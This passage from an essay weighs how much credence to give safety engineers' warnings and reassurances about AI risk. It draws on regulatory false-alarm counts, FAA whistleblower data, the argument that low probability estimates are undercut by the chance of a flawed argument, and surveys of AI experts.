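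Their definition makes false alarms hard to find, because it counts a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. They left out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government had regulated the vaccine for that reason. This makes sense in a study of overregulation, but someone deciding whether to believe a warning would also need to count famous scares that regulators rightly ignored.

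Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed an earlier version of the same count as an attempt to measure false alarms, but questioned its criteria because they labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Four out of 88 is best read as the minimum number of false alarms in that collection.

The Seattle Times examined 728 aviation safety complaints that the FAA received from whistleblowers from 2020 to 2023, according to Flying's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints*. Only about 8.5% led to a finding that someone had broken the rules, and the agency dismissed nearly 40% before the fact-finding phase. It is unclear how many of the dismissed complaints had merit. The FAA says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*.

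An older count suggests almost the opposite. HeraldNet's *Federal watchdog urges stronger air-safety oversight* reports that a federal watchdog received 178 disclosures from FAA employees from 2007 onwards and referred 44 to the Department of Transportation. Investigators substantiated 39 of these, or 89%. If every unreferred disclosure was mistaken, the share falls to 39 of 178, or 22%. The true share could be anywhere in between, depending on how well the watchdog screened the disclosures.

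Neither count shows how many complaints identified a real danger. Boeing largely followed the rules when it certified MCAS, so a complaint about the single sensor could have been right without leading to a finding of a violation. The counts also give the share of warnings that officials upheld, while the calculation above needs the share of sound systems that attracted a warning. To find that, someone would have to count the sound systems nobody complained about.

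Records of unfulfilled warnings are understandably poor. If an organisation heeds a warning, it changes the design, and nobody learns whether the old one would have killed anyone. If it ignores the warning and no accident follows, there is nothing to investigate, although the warning may still have been correct.

Experiments also have trouble measuring how well people identify hazards. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis* compared the risks that participants identified with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, although pooling their results improved them significantly. But specialists who reviewed the participants' apparent false alarms found that some might be credible risks that the expert analysis had left out.

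Because the false-alarm rate is unknown, nobody can say whether an engineer's warning about AI resembles the second row of the table or the third. Still, a warning deserves more weight if the engineer has publicly judged other systems safe, because someone who has never done so might be flagging everything.

### Reassurance with a very small number attached

Some reassurances come as a probability so low that the danger seems not worth discussing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number can mislead even if the calculation behind it is careful. The number is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, and the argument might not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

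P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The formula then gives

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument. Improving the original calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

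A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can fail in its general theory, its model of the particular problem, or its calculation. AECL's 1983 fault tree failed in its model, because it left out programming errors.

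The main example is the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. One analysis of an American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one process that could do this below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported. Others found a gap in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. Correcting it lowered the estimated risk to under 10⁻¹² per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

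*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that as an overall probability. The analysis he published with a colleague contained no such number, but it was more persuasive because it gave three successive arguments. If the first failed and black holes did not decay, the second and third still offered reasons to think the Earth was safe.

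Critics have worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can be absolutely certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. They admit that their own argument could be flawed, but if there is even a 10% chance that it is right, the estimate in the example is still about 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the report's.

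The formula is most useful against extremely low figures. If an argument is probably sound and gives a 10% risk, the small chance of a flaw hardly changes the result. For AI, however, doubts about the argument are usually much larger than 1 in 1,000, and they affect both sides. Suppose that a listener gives any argument about AI catastrophe only a 20% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. An argument for a 50% risk then leaves the listener at

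(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 11%,

while an argument for a one-in-a-billion risk leaves them at 0.8%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a sceptical listener should pull both numbers towards whatever they would believe without the argument. Safety engineers have no special method for setting that starting figure, and neither does anyone else.

### Discounted relative to whom?

If a government gives less weight to safety engineers' judgments, it has to give more to someone else's. The obvious candidates are AI researchers and professional forecasters, but neither group has a tested record on catastrophic risk.

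AI researchers know more than safety engineers about how models work, but many know little about research on how models might go wrong. In a 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of the AI experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Even so, 77% agreed that catastrophic risks should be taken seriously.

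The survey found that people who knew these concepts were more concerned, and suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. It could also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Either way, skill at building AI doesn't by itself make someone a good judge of its dangers, just as designing aircraft didn't make Boeing's engineers good judges of how pilots would react.

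Specialists in AI risk have read the literature, but their estimates have other weaknesses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, describes them. The participants were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, so their probabilities may be less well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely may happen more or less often than 10% of the time. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant rated only the risks in their own area, where their concern might be greatest.

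The organisers chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart. Good forecasters earned their records on questions that were resolved within months or a few years. No AI catastrophe of the kind in dispute has happened so far, which is consistent with both a low and a moderate estimate of the risk. Success at predicting elections or prices is some evidence of good judgment, but relying on it here assumes that this judgment transfers to AI risk, and Ballantyne doubts that kind of transfer.

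Safety engineers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe therefore deserve only slightly less weight than another group's, because all of the estimates are weakly supported. Safety engineers have more practice relevant to judging whether a particular safeguard depends on an unstated assumption than either of the other groups.

### Treating each kind of claim

An engineer's claim that a developer has skipped a standard safety process deserves nearly full weight, as long as the engineer names the standard and the missing step so that others can check.

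A safety engineer's claim that a particular hazard exists deserves enough weight to make the developer investigate it, since investigating a hazard that someone can describe step by step usually takes little effort compared with the harm it could cause. The engineer's list of hazards should never be treated as proof that no others exist.

An engineer who says that nobody has shown a system to be safe is usually judging an argument, which is part of the job. A reader can verify, for example, that a safety case assumes two monitors fail independently. The claim that a system is safe needs much more support: a defined use, safeguards that don't share a weakness, and evidence that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Without these, the claim deserves little weight, however senior the engineer.

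A safety engineer's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, high or low, should count as one informed opinion among several. The engineer's reasons may be valuable even if the estimate isn't. If the engineer calls the danger negligible, other specialists can ask what the argument leaves out and how likely it is to be wrong.

Within each kind of claim, some engineers deserve more trust than others. Independence matters a great deal, and it depends on engineers' training and assumptions as well as on who pays them. Ten engineers who learned the same method and share the same assumptions may provide little more evidence than one, as Japan's electricity companies showed with their tsunami estimates. AI tools could make this worse. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) raises the possibility that engineers who start from an AI-generated hazard analysis will anchor on its framing. If several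 reviewers start with drafts from the same model, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

A safety judgment also deserves more trust when its assumptions are stated, because others can then challenge them. Leveson and Turner could see at once what was wrong with AECL's 1983 analysis because AECL had stated its assumptions. The FAA, however, received Boeing's MCAS rating without the assumptions behind it. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team make the assessment and another try to show that the danger is real, and then having the teams criticise each other's work.

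The hardest evidence to find is a record of engineers' judgments being checked. *The Competence Shadow* argues that safety engineering is hard to measure with the kind of benchmark that has driven progress in AI programming, so an engineer's judgment has no simple score. But engineers could build a partial record by writing down, before each model's release, which safeguards they expect to fail and which to hold. Someone else could compare these lists with later tests and incidents. The results would cover everyday failures much better than catastrophes, but they would begin to show how often an engineer's warnings are false alarms.
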